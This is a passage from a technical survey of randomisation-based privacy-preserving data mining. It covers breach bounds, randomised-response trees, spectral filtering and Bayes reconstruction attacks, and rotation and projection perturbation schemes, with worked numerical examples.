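So about 814 randomised baskets contain the three products, and 800 of them, or 98%, contained all three before randomisation. A shop that sees the trio in a randomised basket goes from 1% to 98% sure that the original basket contained it, because random replacement almost never produces a particular combination by accident. Gehrke writes in *Privacy Breaches in Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* that this randomisation preserves privacy "on average" but not "in the worst case".

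Evfimievski, Gehrke, Srikant and Rakesh Agrawal first tried to fix this in 2002 by adding so many false items that false combinations became as common as true ones. They set the noise so that seeing a pair or trio of items in a randomised basket should not raise the probability that any one of them was in the original basket above 50%. They tested the method on 6.5 million visits to the 1998 football World Cup website, treating each visit as a basket of pages. They found 254 of the 266 pages that appeared in at least 0.2% of visits, and wrongly identified 31 others. For triples of pages, they found 43 of 48 and wrongly identified 26.

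The privacy results fell slightly short of the target. When they checked the actual probabilities, the worst was 53.2% on the World Cup data and 55.4% on a mail-order shop's data, even with correct advance estimates of how common combinations of each size could be. Gehrke listed the method's dependence on such estimates among its weaknesses, along with the lack of a firm guarantee against breaches.

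### Three ways to randomise a number

In 2003, Evfimievski, Gehrke and Srikant defined privacy breaches more generally, using a low probability $\rho_1$ and a high probability $\rho_2$. A report causes an upward breach if it raises the attacker's probability for some property of the person from a prior of at most $\rho_1$ to a posterior of at least $\rho_2$. It causes a downward breach if it lowers that probability from at least $\rho_2$ to at most $\rho_1$. Downward breaches matter because learning that something is almost certainly false can be as damaging as learning that it is true.

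Their example has a secret whole number from 0 to 1,000. The value 0 has probability 1%, and each of the others has probability 0.099%. They compare three ways of randomising it:

- **Keep or replace** reports the true number with probability 20%, and otherwise a random number from 0 to 1,000.
- **Shift** adds a random whole number between −100 and 100, wrapping around at the ends so that 1,000 is next to 0.
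- **Shift or replace** tosses a fair coin, then either shifts the number as above or replaces it with a random one.

Suppose the report is 0. The attacker's probabilities for two properties are then as follows:

| What the attacker sees | True number is 0 | True number is outside 200–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 40.5% |
| Keep or replace reports 0 | 72% | 83% |
| Shift reports 0 | 4.8% | 100% |
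| Shift or replace reports 0 | 2.9% | 71% |

As with the baskets, keep-or-replace nearly reveals the exact number, because a true 0 produces a reported 0 far more often than any other number does. Shift hides the exact number well, since 201 different numbers could have produced the report. But all of them lie within 100 of zero, counting around the circle, so the attacker becomes certain that the second property holds. Only the combined method avoids both results. At worst in the table, it raises the probability of a fairly likely property from 40.5% to 71%.

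Choosing a randomisation by table is impractical because a number from 0 to 1,000 has $2^{1001}$ possible properties. The collector also has to choose before seeing any data, and so doesn't know the priors.

### Amplification

Evfimievski and colleagues avoid both difficulties by looking only at the randomisation. Write $p[x \to y]$ for the probability that a true value $x$ produces the report $y$. The method is at most $\gamma$-amplifying if, for every report $y$ and every two true values $x_1$ and $x_2$,

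$$\frac{p[x_1 \to y]}{p[x_2 \to y]} \le \gamma.$$

For any given report, no true value may be more than $\gamma$ times as likely as another to produce it. This single bound limits what an attacker can learn from the report about any property of the true value.

To see why, take any property $Q$ with prior probability $q$, and let $P(x)$ be the prior probability of each true value. After the report $y$, Bayes' rule gives the odds that $Q$ is true:

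$$\frac{\Pr(Q \mid y)}{\Pr(\text{not } Q \mid y)} = \frac{\sum_{x \in Q} P(x)\,p[x \to y]}{\sum_{x \notin Q} P(x)\,p[x \to y]}.$$

The numerator is at most $q$ times the largest of the probabilities $p[x \to y]$. The denominator is at least $1 - q$ times the smallest. Since the largest is at most $\gamma$ times the smallest, the odds after the report are at most

$$\gamma \cdot \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

An upward breach needs prior odds of at most $\rho_1/(1-\rho_1)$ and posterior odds of at least $\rho_2/(1-\rho_2)$. It is therefore impossible whenever

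$$\gamma < \frac{\rho_2\,(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1\,(1-\rho_2)}.$$

The same condition rules out downward breaches, because a property becomes less likely exactly when its opposite becomes more likely.

To prevent any jump from 5% to 50%, $\gamma$ must be below (0.5 × 0.95)/(0.05 × 0.5) = 19. Gehrke, in *Statistical Privacy For Privacy Preserving Information Sharing*, also works out that any $\gamma$ below 4,851 is enough to prevent a jump from 1% to 98%, the size of the breach in the basket example.

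The three methods can now be compared without a table of properties. For keep-or-replace, a true 0 is reported as 0 with probability 0.2 + 0.8/1,001, and any other number is reported as 0 with probability 0.8/1,001. The ratio is 251. Multiplying odds of 1 to 99 by 251 gives a probability of 72%, which matches the table, so the bound is tight in this case. For shift, some numbers can never produce a reported 0, so the ratio is infinite. For shift-or-replace, the ratio is 1 + 1,001/201, or just under 6. Vitaly Shmatikov concludes in his course slides on the paper that, with this method, no property with a prior of 14% or less can reach 50%.

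The 2000 scheme fails this test at every noise setting, because neither uniform nor Gaussian noise bounds the ratio. Warner's coin-flip survey passes, with $\gamma = 3$.

Amplification changed what a designer could promise. According to the abstract of the 2003 paper, it guarantees limits on breaches "without any knowledge of the distribution of the original data". *Local Differential Privacy* (2019), a tutorial, treats the amplification condition as equivalent to the guarantee that researchers later named local differential privacy, with $\gamma$ in place of $e^{\varepsilon}$.

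A $\gamma$ just below 19 stops a 5% suspicion from reaching 50%, but it lets a 50% suspicion reach almost 95%. The bound also covers only one report from one person. Gehrke's model assumes that each customer's data is independent of everybody else's. If four members of a family share a hereditary condition and each answers a coin survey about it, an attacker who knows that they share it can triple the odds up to four times, for a factor of up to 81.

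The guarantee also requires more noise when there are many possible answers. Suppose each person reports their true number with some probability and otherwise picks one of the other 1,000 numbers at random. To keep $\gamma$ at 19, the probability of reporting the truth can be at most 19/1,019, or 1.9%. For a yes-or-no question, it can be as high as 95% at the same $\gamma$.

### Randomised-response trees under the same test

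*Using Randomized Response Techniques for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Du and Zhan, 2003) returned to the problem of growing a decision tree, using Warner's survey method instead of additive noise. Every attribute is a yes-or-no answer, coded as 1 or 0. Each user tells the truth about all the answers with probability $\theta$, and otherwise reverses all of them. A user whose true record is 110 therefore sends either 110 or 001.

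A single draw for the whole record makes the correction simple. Suppose the program has reached a node for people with a 1 on one attribute and a 0 on another, and it needs to know how many there are. Call the true share of such people $P(10)$ and the share with the opposite answers $P(01)$. The shares among the reports, marked with a star, are

$$P^*(10) = \theta P(10) + (1-\theta)P(01), \qquad P^*(01) = \theta P(01) + (1-\theta)P(10).$$

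These are two equations with two unknowns. If $\theta$ = 0.7 and the reported shares are 24% and 16%, the true share $P(10)$ is (0.7 × 0.24 − 0.3 × 0.16)/0.4, or 30%. The method works the same way for a combination of ten attributes, since each combination mixes with only one other. The program uses these shares to compute how mixed each group is (with entropy, where Agrawal and Srikant used the Gini index) and chooses its splits accordingly.

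Du and Zhan tested this on 10,000 records from a US census dataset, using its 14 attributes to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They split every attribute into two halves, disguised the training records, grew a tree and tested it on undisguised records, repeating this 50 times for each value of $\theta$. When $\theta$ was at least 0.6 or at most 0.4, the trees were nearly as accurate as one grown from the true data. When $\theta$ was close to 0.5, the average accuracy dropped and accuracy varied much more between runs.

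Their privacy analysis is one paragraph long and considers a single attribute. For one attribute, amplification supports their analysis. A person whose true value is 1 reports a 1 with probability $\theta$, and a person whose true value is 0 reports a 1 with probability $1-\theta$. At $\theta$ = 0.7 the ratio of these probabilities is 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, which is a better limit than the coin survey's.

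For the whole record, the ratio has no limit. Someone whose record is 110 reports 110 with probability 0.7, and someone whose record is 001 reports 110 with probability 0.3. Someone whose record is 100 can never report 110, so the ratio between the first and third probabilities is 0.7 to 0. With 14 attributes there are 16,384 possible records, and a report rules out all but two of them.

An attacker can often tell whether a report is true or reversed. Anyone who knows one of the target's answers for certain, such as their sex, can check it against the report. If it matches, all the other answers are true, and otherwise they are all false. Some reports can't be true, such as one saying that somebody owns no home but has a home mortgage, so they must be reversed. Reversal also never changes whether two answers agree, just as adding 1,000 doesn't change whether a number is odd in Dinur and Nissim's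 example.

The finished tree can also help an attacker. Du and Zhan allow the class label to stay undisguised when it isn't sensitive. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.7 and the tree predicts the class correctly for about 80% of people. An attacker runs both the reported record and its reversal through the tree. If only the reported version predicts the person's known class, the odds that the report is genuine rise from 7:3 to 28:3, or 90%. If only the reversed version does, the odds fall to 7:12, and the reversed record becomes the better guess.

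Reversing each answer independently would give a finite ratio for the whole record, but the ratios for the individual answers multiply. At $\theta$ = 0.7, the ratio for 14 attributes is $(0.7/0.3)^{14}$, or about 142,000. Keeping the ratio for the whole record to 19 would mean that each answer is true with a probability of only 0.55.

Du and Zhan rejected independent reversal because data quality falls so quickly as attributes are added, and a calculation supports this. If 10,000 people are spread evenly over the eight possible combinations of three answers, each combination has 1,250 people. With independent reversal at 0.55, the estimate of each count has a typical error of about 11,000, more than the total number of people. With their joint reversal at 0.7, the error is about 66.

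## 2003 to 2005: recovering individual records from the noise

Agrawal and Aggarwal had shown that the interval measure overstated privacy, but they gave no procedure for recovering people's values. Kargupta and colleagues published one, called spectral filtering, in 2003. Their paper won the best paper award at that year's IEEE data mining conference, according to Washington State University's *Privacy-Sensitive Data Mining from Multi-Party Distributed Data*. The attack works on the whole noisy table at once. Independent noise varies about equally in every direction, but real data often varies mostly in a few, so an attacker who keeps only those few directions keeps most of the data and removes most of the noise.

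### How much pure noise can vary

Consider a table that contains nothing but noise, with an independent draw of variance σ² in every cell. Given unlimited rows, every column would have variance σ², every pair of columns would have covariance 0, and every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix would equal σ². In a table of limited size, some columns look slightly related by chance, so the variance comes out above σ² in some directions and below it in others. Random matrix theory, the branch of mathematics that studies tables of random numbers, gives limits for this spread. If there are Q rows for every column and the table is large, the eigenvalues fall between

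$$\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{Q}}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{Q}}\right)^2.$$

A table with 300 rows and 35 columns has Q = 8.57, so the limits are 0.43σ² and 1.80σ². With 100,000 rows and nine columns, the size of Agrawal and Srikant's training sets, they are 0.98σ² and 1.02σ². The limits move closer together as more people take part, so an attacker knows more exactly what the noise looks like.

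Since the noise is independent of the data, the covariance matrix of a noisy table with enough rows is close to the sum of the data's covariance matrix and the noise's. Each eigenvalue of such a sum must equal the corresponding eigenvalue of the data plus an amount between the smallest and largest noise eigenvalues. If the data hardly varies in some direction, the noisy eigenvalue there will lie between those two noise eigenvalues. An eigenvalue above the largest noise eigenvalue must come partly from the data.

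### The filter step by step

Liu, Giannella and Kargupta, in *A Survey of Attack Techniques on Privacy-Preserving Data Perturbation Methods*, set out the attack in four steps:

1. Subtract each column's average from the noisy table.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the result, with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
3. Calculate the upper limit for pure noise from the published noise variance, and keep only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed it.
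4. Project every noisy record onto the kept directions, which removes whatever part of the record lies in the others.

If $Y$ is the noisy table with its averages subtracted and one row per person, and the columns of $V$ are the kept eigenvectors, the estimate of the true table is

$$\hat{X} = Y\,V\,V^{T}.$$

Adding the averages back gives values on the original scale.

Height and arm span illustrate the projection. Their covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of 190 for overall size and 10 for relative arm length. Suppose 300 people add noise of variance 100 to both measurements, which raises the eigenvalues to about 290 and 110. The limits for pure noise are 84 and 117, so the attacker keeps the first direction and drops the second. This replaces both of a person's noisy deviations from average with the mean of the two.

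For example, a person might be 178 cm tall with an arm span of 176 cm, in a population that averages 170 cm for both. If they add noise of +14 and −8, they report 192 and 168, which are 22 above average and 2 below. The mean of those deviations is +10, so the attacker estimates 180 cm for both. The errors are 2 and 4 cm, compared with 14 and 8 cm in the reported values.

Keeping the noise distribution secret would not help much. Datta, Kargupta and Sivakumar, in *Homeland Defense, Privacy-Sensitive Data Mining, and Random Value Distortion*, estimated the noise variance from the noisy table itself. They tried a series of variances and chose the one for which the eigenvalues predicted by random matrix theory best fit the small eigenvalues they observed. Averaged over 100 such searches, with outliers removed, the estimate was 0.664 for a true variance of 0.68. In all their experiments, the estimate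 was within 10% of the true variance.

### Tests on waves, music and networks

Kargupta and colleagues began with an artificial table of 300 rows and 35 columns. The values in each column followed a regular pattern down the rows, such as a sine, square or triangle wave. They measured the noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the data divided by the variance of the noise. For one sine-wave column with a ratio of 1.53, the filtered values followed the true curve closely.

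They describe the 35 columns as independent, but the filter could not have worked if that were so. They report that the data's smaller eigenvalues were negligible, which happens only when columns are strongly related. Unrelated columns of similar variance would have left the filter no directions to discard in which the data hardly varied. Guo, Wu and Li (2008) built a similar table in *Determining error bounds for spectral filtering based reconstruction methods*, and they generated all 35 columns from six independent ones.

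Kargupta and colleagues also filtered a music recording, which is a single column of numbers. They cut it into segments of equal length and made each segment a column of a table. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.3, the filtered waveform was close to the original.

The filter worked reasonably well down to a ratio of 1, where the noise has as much variance as the data. Below that, Kargupta and colleagues found the estimates "too erroneous". This was partly because of how they chose directions. Keeping a direction recovers the data's variance there, λ, but also lets in noise of variance σ². It helps only if λ is greater than σ², which means the noisy eigenvalue is greater than 2σ². They kept every direction whose eigenvalue was above the limit for pure noise, even if it brought in more noise than data.

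Guo and colleagues compared the two rules on their own table, which had 30,000 rows. They measured the total size of the error relative to the total size of the data, so that guessing zero everywhere scores 1:

| Size of noise relative to data | Error when keeping everything above the noise limit | Error when keeping eigenvalues of at least 2σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1.18 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
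| 1.68 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 2.99 | 1.25 | 0.96 |

In the second row, the noise has 1.4 times the variance of the data, well past the point where Kargupta and colleagues saw the filter fail. The better rule's squared error is still only 0.45², or about 20%, of the squared size of the data. In the last row, the original rule does worse than guessing zero, and the better rule does barely better than guessing zero.

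The filter also did poorly on Ionosphere, a real dataset from a public collection, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.11. Real measurements contain randomness that the filter cannot separate from the added noise. Kargupta and colleagues asked whether losing this random part matters, since data mining is meant to find regular patterns. It matters for privacy, because the filter recovers what can be predicted from a person's other attributes, and the part it loses includes whatever is peculiar to that person.

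Dutta, Kargupta and colleagues, in *Analysis Of Privacy Preserving Random Perturbation Techniques*, tried the filter on tables of yes-or-no values. One table recorded which of 100 points in a network were linked, and another recorded which of ten products appeared in each of 20 shopping baskets. The filtered baskets closely resembled the originals, and for networks the error fell considerably as the number of points grew. Both tables followed strict artificial rules about which entries occurred together. The noise in the network test could also add links but never remove them, so an attacker would know without a filter that any link missing from the noisy table was missing from the original.

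These tests show that the filter can recover individual values when a table has strong structure. They are weaker evidence about customer records, which look much less like sine waves. Most of the results are also plots with no numerical measure of error.

### A single column of independent values

Kargupta and colleagues also tested the filter by repeating one of Agrawal and Srikant's own experiments. They took a column of values between 0 and 1 with the triangular distribution from the 2000 paper, added Gaussian noise, then cut the column into pieces and filtered it as they had the music. They reported that the estimates were very close to the true values and concluded that the filter breaches the protection of the 2000 scheme.

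They also describe these values as independent of each other, but if that were true, no method could have produced such estimates. Other people's reports help an attacker learn the distribution of true values, but once the attacker knows it, those reports contain nothing more about a given person. Liu and colleagues make the same point in a footnote. The smallest mean squared error any method can achieve is then that of the posterior mean, the average of a person's possible true values weighted by their posterior probabilities.

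In the earlier example of 1,200 people with true values of 0 or 1, the 800 who reported 0 or 1 each have a 25% chance of a true 1, so the posterior mean is 0.25 for all of them. The expected squared error of that estimate is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, the same as for someone who knew the distribution but had seen no reports. Splitting the column of 1,200 reports into twelve columns of 100 doesn't change that. In the triangle experiment of 2000, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, and even the best method would typically miss by more than 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

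When the values are independent, the new columns have no covariance, and each has the variance of the data plus that of the noise. All the eigenvalues are therefore about the same size. If there are many rows per column, they all exceed the limit for pure noise, so the filter keeps every direction and returns the noisy values unchanged.

The order of the rows must therefore have carried information. Kargupta and colleagues don't report how they ordered the values, but the earlier tests by Datta and colleagues used data with a triangular "trend", which rises and falls steadily down the rows. Neighbouring values in such a column are similar, so an attacker can recover them by a kind of averaging. This also works for music, because a steady note repeats the same wave many times.

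The attack remains serious for data that comes in a sequence. *Decoy* (2026) describes a test of additive Gaussian noise on four sets of time series, using a model trained to predict the true values from the noisy ones. The model's squared error averaged 5% of the error from always guessing the midpoint of the range, and was below 1% on some datasets. The midpoint is a weak baseline, since guessing the average would do at least as well. In a table of customers, the row order matters only if it reflects something, such as postcode or date of joining, and a collector can remove that information by shuffling the rows.

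### Correlation between attributes

Shuffling rows leaves the relationships between columns intact. Du's slides *When Does Randomization Fail to Protect Privacy?* start from the known danger of adding fresh noise to the same number several times. If somebody reports a value t as t + R₁, t + R₂ and so on up to t + Rₘ, the noise in the average of the reports has a variance of only σ²/m. Agrawal and Srikant's users alter each value only once, but a record whose attributes are all equal, (x, x, x, x), has the same effect in a single submission. A record whose attributes are strongly correlated has nearly the same effect.

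Huang, Du and Chen (2005), in *Deriving private information from randomized data*, identified correlation between attributes as the key factor in the success of spectral filtering. They found that the higher the correlation, the more accurately an attacker can reconstruct the data, and they proposed two attacks that use correlation directly.

To see what correlation adds, start with an attacker who ignores it and considers one attribute at a time. If the attribute has average μ and variance s² and the person reports y, the best estimate of this kind is

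$$\hat{x} = \mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,(y-\mu), \qquad \text{with mean squared error}\quad \frac{s^2\sigma^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

For height, with s² and σ² both equal to 100, this is the familiar halfway guess, with an error of 50.

**The principal-component method.** Principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, ordered by variance. Huang and colleagues' first attack estimates this matrix for the true data. Independent noise adds σ² to each column's variance and leaves the covariances unchanged, so the attacker subtracts σ² from the diagonal of the noisy matrix. In the height example, the noisy matrix has 200 on the diagonal and 90 elsewhere, and subtracting 100 from the diagonal restores the true matrix. The attacker then projects the noisy records onto the top k principal components, as in spectral filtering, but needs no random matrix theory.

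Because noise spreads evenly over all n directions, projecting onto k of them keeps a share k/n of it. Du's slides give a sense of the trade: dropping half the directions removes half of the noise, but with strongly correlated attributes it may remove less than 10% of the data's variation. If $\lambda_{k+1}, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the data's variances in the dropped directions, the mean squared error per value is

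$$\frac{k}{n}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}\lambda_j .$$

For height and arm span with k = 1, this is 50 + 5 = 55. The two-attribute attack is slightly worse than the one-attribute estimate because a projection keeps or drops each direction entirely, rather than moving the estimate partway towards the average.

**The Bayes estimate.** The second attack of Huang and colleagues does both. It assumes that the data and the noise follow bell curves, and it looks for the record that is most probable given the report. Liu and colleagues give the formula. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the true data, $\mu$ its averages, $I$ the identity matrix and $y$ one person's noisy record,

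$$\hat{x} = \left(\Sigma^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}I\right)^{-1}\left(\Sigma^{-1}\mu + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,y\right).$$

The formula is a weighted average of the population's averages and the person's report. In a direction where the data has variance λ, the report gets a weight of λ/(λ + σ²), and the mean squared error per value is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda_j\,\sigma^2}{\lambda_j+\sigma^2}.$$

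For height and arm span, the weights are 0.66 for overall size and 0.09 for relative arm length. The error is 37, lower than the 50 for the one-attribute attacker and the 55 for the projection.

The formula in this attack needs only the averages and the covariance matrix, and an attacker can estimate both from a large noisy table. Guo and colleagues object that the attack makes strong assumptions, since the attacker must know that both distributions are bell-shaped and what they are. Liu and colleagues call the assumption about the data quite strong. But if the data isn't bell-shaped, the formula's mean squared error is the same, because it depends only on variances and covariances, although the formula no longer gives the most probable record. An attacker who knows the true shape can do at least as well.

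### Ten attributes that share a common part

Suppose each person has ten test scores that mostly reflect one general ability. Each score is the sum of a common part, which has variance 1 and is the same in all ten, and a part specific to that score, which has variance 0.05. The population average is 0, and everyone adds independent noise of variance 1 to each score.

The data's variance in the shared direction is 10 × 1 + 0.05 = 10.05, and in each of the other nine directions it is 0.05. By the formula above, the error of the Bayes estimate is

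$$\frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{10.05}{11.05} + 9\times\frac{0.05}{1.05}\right) = 0.134.$$

The other attacks compare as follows:

| What the attacker does | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses the average, without seeing any reports | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Takes each noisy score at face value | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Estimates each score from its own report | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Projects onto the shared direction | 0.145 | 0.38 |
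| Uses the Bayes estimate on all ten | 0.134 | 0.37 |

If a person's first reported score is 2.4 but their ten reports average 0.6, the attacker would estimate the first true score at 1.23 from the first report alone and at 0.63 from all ten. The second estimate is lower because the other nine reports show that most of the 2.4 was noise.

The interval measure is the same in every row of the table. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the interval is 3.92 wide at 95% confidence. If all the values follow bell curves, an attacker who estimates each score from one report can narrow it to 2.81, and an attacker who uses all ten reports can narrow it to 1.43. Raising the error of the ten-score attack back to 0.51 would take a noise variance of 8.7 instead of 1. A collector who fixes the noise before seeing any data cannot know how large a correction to make.

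The part of each score that is unrelated to the others remains hidden. With 100 such scores the error would be 0.057, and with any number it would stay above 0.047, nearly the full 0.05 variance of that unrelated part. If the ten scores were unrelated and each had variance 1.05, the Bayes estimate of a score would have an error of 0.51, and the other nine reports would not help estimate it.

Agrawal and Srikant's artificial data was closer to the unrelated case, so it could not have shown the problem clearly. Salary and commission were linked, but with Gaussian noise at 100% privacy, the Bayes formula estimates a salary with a typical error of about 25K from the salary report alone and still about 22K when the commission report is added.

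Guo and colleagues tested the filter on real data, the six numeric attributes of the Adult dataset (32,561 US census records), after rescaling each attribute to run from 0 to 1. They added moderate noise, equivalent to 28% to 53% on the privacy scale from 2000. The original rule for choosing directions kept all six at every noise level, so it returned the noisy values unchanged. No other choice of directions did better at the lowest noise level, but at the highest, keeping only two cut the squared error by a third.

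The filter therefore had little correlation to exploit among six weakly related attributes. But a projection is a poor attack on such data, and its failure is weak evidence about how well the Bayes estimate would do. Companies also often hold many more than six attributes per person.

Huang and colleagues suggested adding noise with correlations similar to those of the data, which made both of their attacks less accurate. *Enabling Multi-level Trust in Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (2011) repeats the advice. A formal guarantee instead limits what the whole noisy record can reveal, no matter how its attributes are related.

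### Bounds on the reconstruction error

Guo and colleagues wanted to replace test results with proved limits on the error of spectral filtering. They derived an upper bound, which an attacker could use to judge how close an estimate must be to the truth, and a lower bound, which a data owner could use to decide how much noise to add.

The upper bound is the sum of two errors. The first is the noise left in the directions the attacker keeps, as in the principal-component method. The second arises because the attacker estimates those directions from noisy data, so they may be slightly wrong. This error grows with the effect of the noise on the covariance matrix, and shrinks as the gap widens between the smallest eigenvalue the attacker keeps and the largest one the attacker drops.

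The bound can be very loose. In the ten-score example with many people, it guarantees only that the mean squared error is at most 3.8, while the projection's actual error is 0.145 and even guessing the average gives 1.05. This is because independent noise adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and leaves the directions unchanged, but the bound allows for all of that added amount changing the directions. An attacker's estimates may therefore be very accurate even when the bound is too loose to be useful.

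The lower bound holds because an estimate built from k directions cannot reproduce any variation outside them, so its error is at least the variation that the best k directions leave out. Guo and colleagues propose that the owner choose a tolerable error and find the largest k for which the lower bound is at least that large. (Their printed rule for finding k uses a sum of squares where it needs the square root.) The owner then sets the noise variance between the data's kth and (k + 1)th eigenvalues, so that an attacker who follows the 2σ² rule keeps k directions. Guo and colleagues call the result a "worst case security assurance".

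The lower bound on the attacker's error holds only for estimates that use at most k directions, and attackers can use all of them. Suppose a table has ten unrelated attributes, each with variance 0.9, and the noise has variance 1. Every noisy eigenvalue is about 1.9, below the threshold of 2, so the rule drops all ten directions and the attacker guesses the average. The error is 0.9, which equals the lower bound. An attacker who instead moves each estimate 47% of the way from the average to the reported value has an error of 0.47. A data owner who relied on the bound would overestimate the attacker's error by a factor of almost two.

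The owner also needs the eigenvalues of the true data to calculate the bound. A trusted party in the central model has them, but in Agrawal and Srikant's scheme nobody can calculate the bound when choosing the noise.

Both bounds apply only to the total error over the whole table. Guo and colleagues sketch a version of the upper bound for a single record, but it depends on the noise added to that record, which the attacker doesn't know, so it can hold only with some probability. They give no lower bound for a single record, so a table can meet the owner's target in total while an attacker recovers some people's values almost exactly.

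## 2005 to 2013: repaired perturbation schemes and the attacks on them

Independent noise failed to protect data because it spreads evenly in all directions, unlike real data. Some researchers responded by adding noise that varies in the same directions as the data. Others multiplied the table by a secret matrix, which mixes the attributes but keeps similar records close together. Kargupta, whose group had published the filtering attack on independent noise, worked both on the matrix schemes and on attacks against them.

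### Noise with the data's own correlations

Noise correlated like the data weakens the attacks of Huang and colleagues, as the example of height and arm span shows. If the noise has the same covariance matrix as the data, an attacker who keeps only overall size also keeps 95% of the noise variance (190 out of 200), compared with half when the noise is independent. The mean squared error rises from 55 to 100, which is no better than taking the reports at face value.

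The Bayes estimate loses its advantage too. If the noise's covariance matrix is c times the data's, the weight on the report is λ/(λ + cλ) = 1/(1 + c) in every direction. The best estimate of each attribute therefore lies the same fraction of the way from the average to that attribute's report, and the reports of the other attributes give no further information. In the example of ten test scores, matched noise of variance 1 leaves an error of 0.51, compared with 0.134 for independent noise.

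Matched noise makes the data less useful to the analyst, because averaging related attributes helped the analyst as well as the attacker. Switching from independent to matched noise raises the variance of the noise in the average of a person's ten scores from 0.1 to 0.96, so a decision tree that separates strong students from weak ones has to work with much noisier data. Matching the noise also requires somebody to know the correlations before adding it, and in Agrawal and Srikant's plan nobody does.

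Matched noise also hides some facts less well than independent noise does. The difference between a person's arm span and height has a standard deviation of 4.5 cm in this population. Matched noise adds an error to that difference with a standard deviation of only 4.5 cm, compared with 14 cm for independent noise. If somebody's arm span exceeds their height by 20 cm, matched noise will usually leave that visible.

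### Rotating the table

If we plot each person as a point with one axis per attribute, multiplying the table by an orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects all the points about the origin, so the distance between any two people stays the same. Liu, Kargupta and Ryan's *Random Projection-based Multiplicative Data Perturbation for Privacy Preserving Distributed Data Mining* (2006) describes two organisations that multiply their tables by the same secret matrix so that a third party can analyse the combined data. This scheme needs a trusted holder of the true records, which Agrawal and Srikant's customers did not have.

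Chen and Liu, in *Geometric Data Perturbation for Privacy Preserving Outsourced Data Mining*, proved that many classifiers work as well on rotated data as on the original. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives a person the most common label among the most similar training records, and rotation does not change which records those are. They rotated each of 12 datasets ten times. A support vector machine, which separates classes with a curved boundary, had the same accuracy on all 12 after rotation. Nearest-neighbour accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points on average. A perceptron, a simple linear classifier, lost up to 8.7 points.

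Ordinary decision trees work poorly on rotated data because they split on one column at a time, and each rotated column mixes all the attributes. Suppose ages and salaries, after rescaling, are spread evenly over a square, and a person's class depends only on whether their age is in the upper half of the range. On the original data, one split classifies everyone correctly. After a 45-degree rotation, the class boundary runs diagonally across the released columns, so the best single split misclassifies 25% of people, and a tree with three splits still misclassifies 8%. More splits would approximate the diagonal with a staircase, but each would rest on fewer records.

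Rotation can also happen to simplify a tree. Among the six loan applicants, age plus salary in thousands is at most 83 for high-risk applicants and at least 102 for low-risk applicants, so a 45-degree rotation would reduce their tree to one question. Chen and Liu list regression trees among the methods that rotation doesn't affect, but this is true only of trees that divide people by distance.

### Separating the mixed attributes

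Liu, Kargupta and Ryan identified independent component analysis (ICA) as a threat to rotation. ICA separates mixed signals, such as several voices recorded by several microphones, by finding the combinations of the recordings that are as independent of one another as possible.

A rotated table is a linear mixture of its original attributes, so an attacker can try to separate them with independent component analysis (ICA). If age and salary are independent and spread evenly, the true points fill a rectangle and the released points fill a tilted one. An attacker can tell from the edges how far to turn it back. ICA needs at least as many released columns as original attributes, and at most one attribute may follow a bell curve, because two independent bell curves with equal variances form a round cloud that looks the same at every angle. ICA does not identify which recovered column is which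 attribute, or its scale, but an attacker who knows the range and distribution of each attribute can match them up.

Unlike spectral filtering, ICA works best when attributes are independent. Chen and Liu argue that attributes in real tables are seldom independent enough for ICA to work well. They propose that the owner generate many random rotations, run an ICA attack on each, and keep one that resists it. In their tests, some rotations gave very little protection, but 50 rounds were enough to find a much better one for each dataset.

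An attacker can undo that choice by applying another random rotation to the released table, which gives a randomly rotated table whatever rotation the owner picked. The attacker can repeat this many times and keep the result whose columns best match the known distributions.

### Releasing fewer columns than attributes

Liu, Kargupta and Ryan proposed random projection instead. The data owner multiplies each record of m attributes by a random matrix to get k values, where k is smaller than m. This preserves distances between records only approximately. They prove that if m is at least 2k − 1, no linear filter of the kind ICA uses can isolate a single attribute. When they compressed four audio signals into two, ICA recovered none of the originals.

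One test grouped 600 time series of 60 values each into six clusters. Projecting the 60 columns onto 30 changed the size of each cluster by at most one series, but projecting them onto ten increased one cluster from 41 to 65. Chen and Liu had worse results with classifiers on tables that mostly had fewer than 20 attributes, and concluded that the models were generally not useful. For 1,000 people, the mathematical result behind the method guarantees that distances are preserved to within about 10% only if the release has roughly 6,000 columns.

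A projected record gives k equations for m unknowns, so infinitely many records fit it. Liu, Kargupta and Ryan conclude that nobody can find the exact value of any attribute, even if the matrix leaks. But an attacker rarely needs the exact value. Suppose the owner releases only 0.6 times a person's height plus 0.8 times their arm span, each measured from its average. Infinitely many pairs fit any released number, but most are unlikely because they combine a tall person with short arms or the reverse. An attacker who knows the matrix and the covariances can estimate the height with a typical error of 2.6 cm, compared with 10 cm from guessing the average.

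They did calculate an error for the case in which the matrix leaks, and describe it as a privacy measure "in the worst case". Their attacker multiplies the released record by the transposed matrix. For a record $x$, the expected squared error of the estimate of attribute $i$ is

$$\frac{2}{k}x_i^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \ne i} x_j^2 .$$

This error, summed over all m attributes, is (m + 1)/k times the sum of the record's squared values. Since k is smaller than m, the attacker does worse than someone who guesses zero for every value. The calculation therefore gives no useful limit on how well a better attacker could do.

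### Three known records locate a fourth

Rotation has a weakness that does not depend on how the data is distributed. Liu, Giannella and Kargupta examined what an attacker could do with a few true records from the table in *An Attacker's View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (2006). Such records are easy to get because customers know their own and can pool them.

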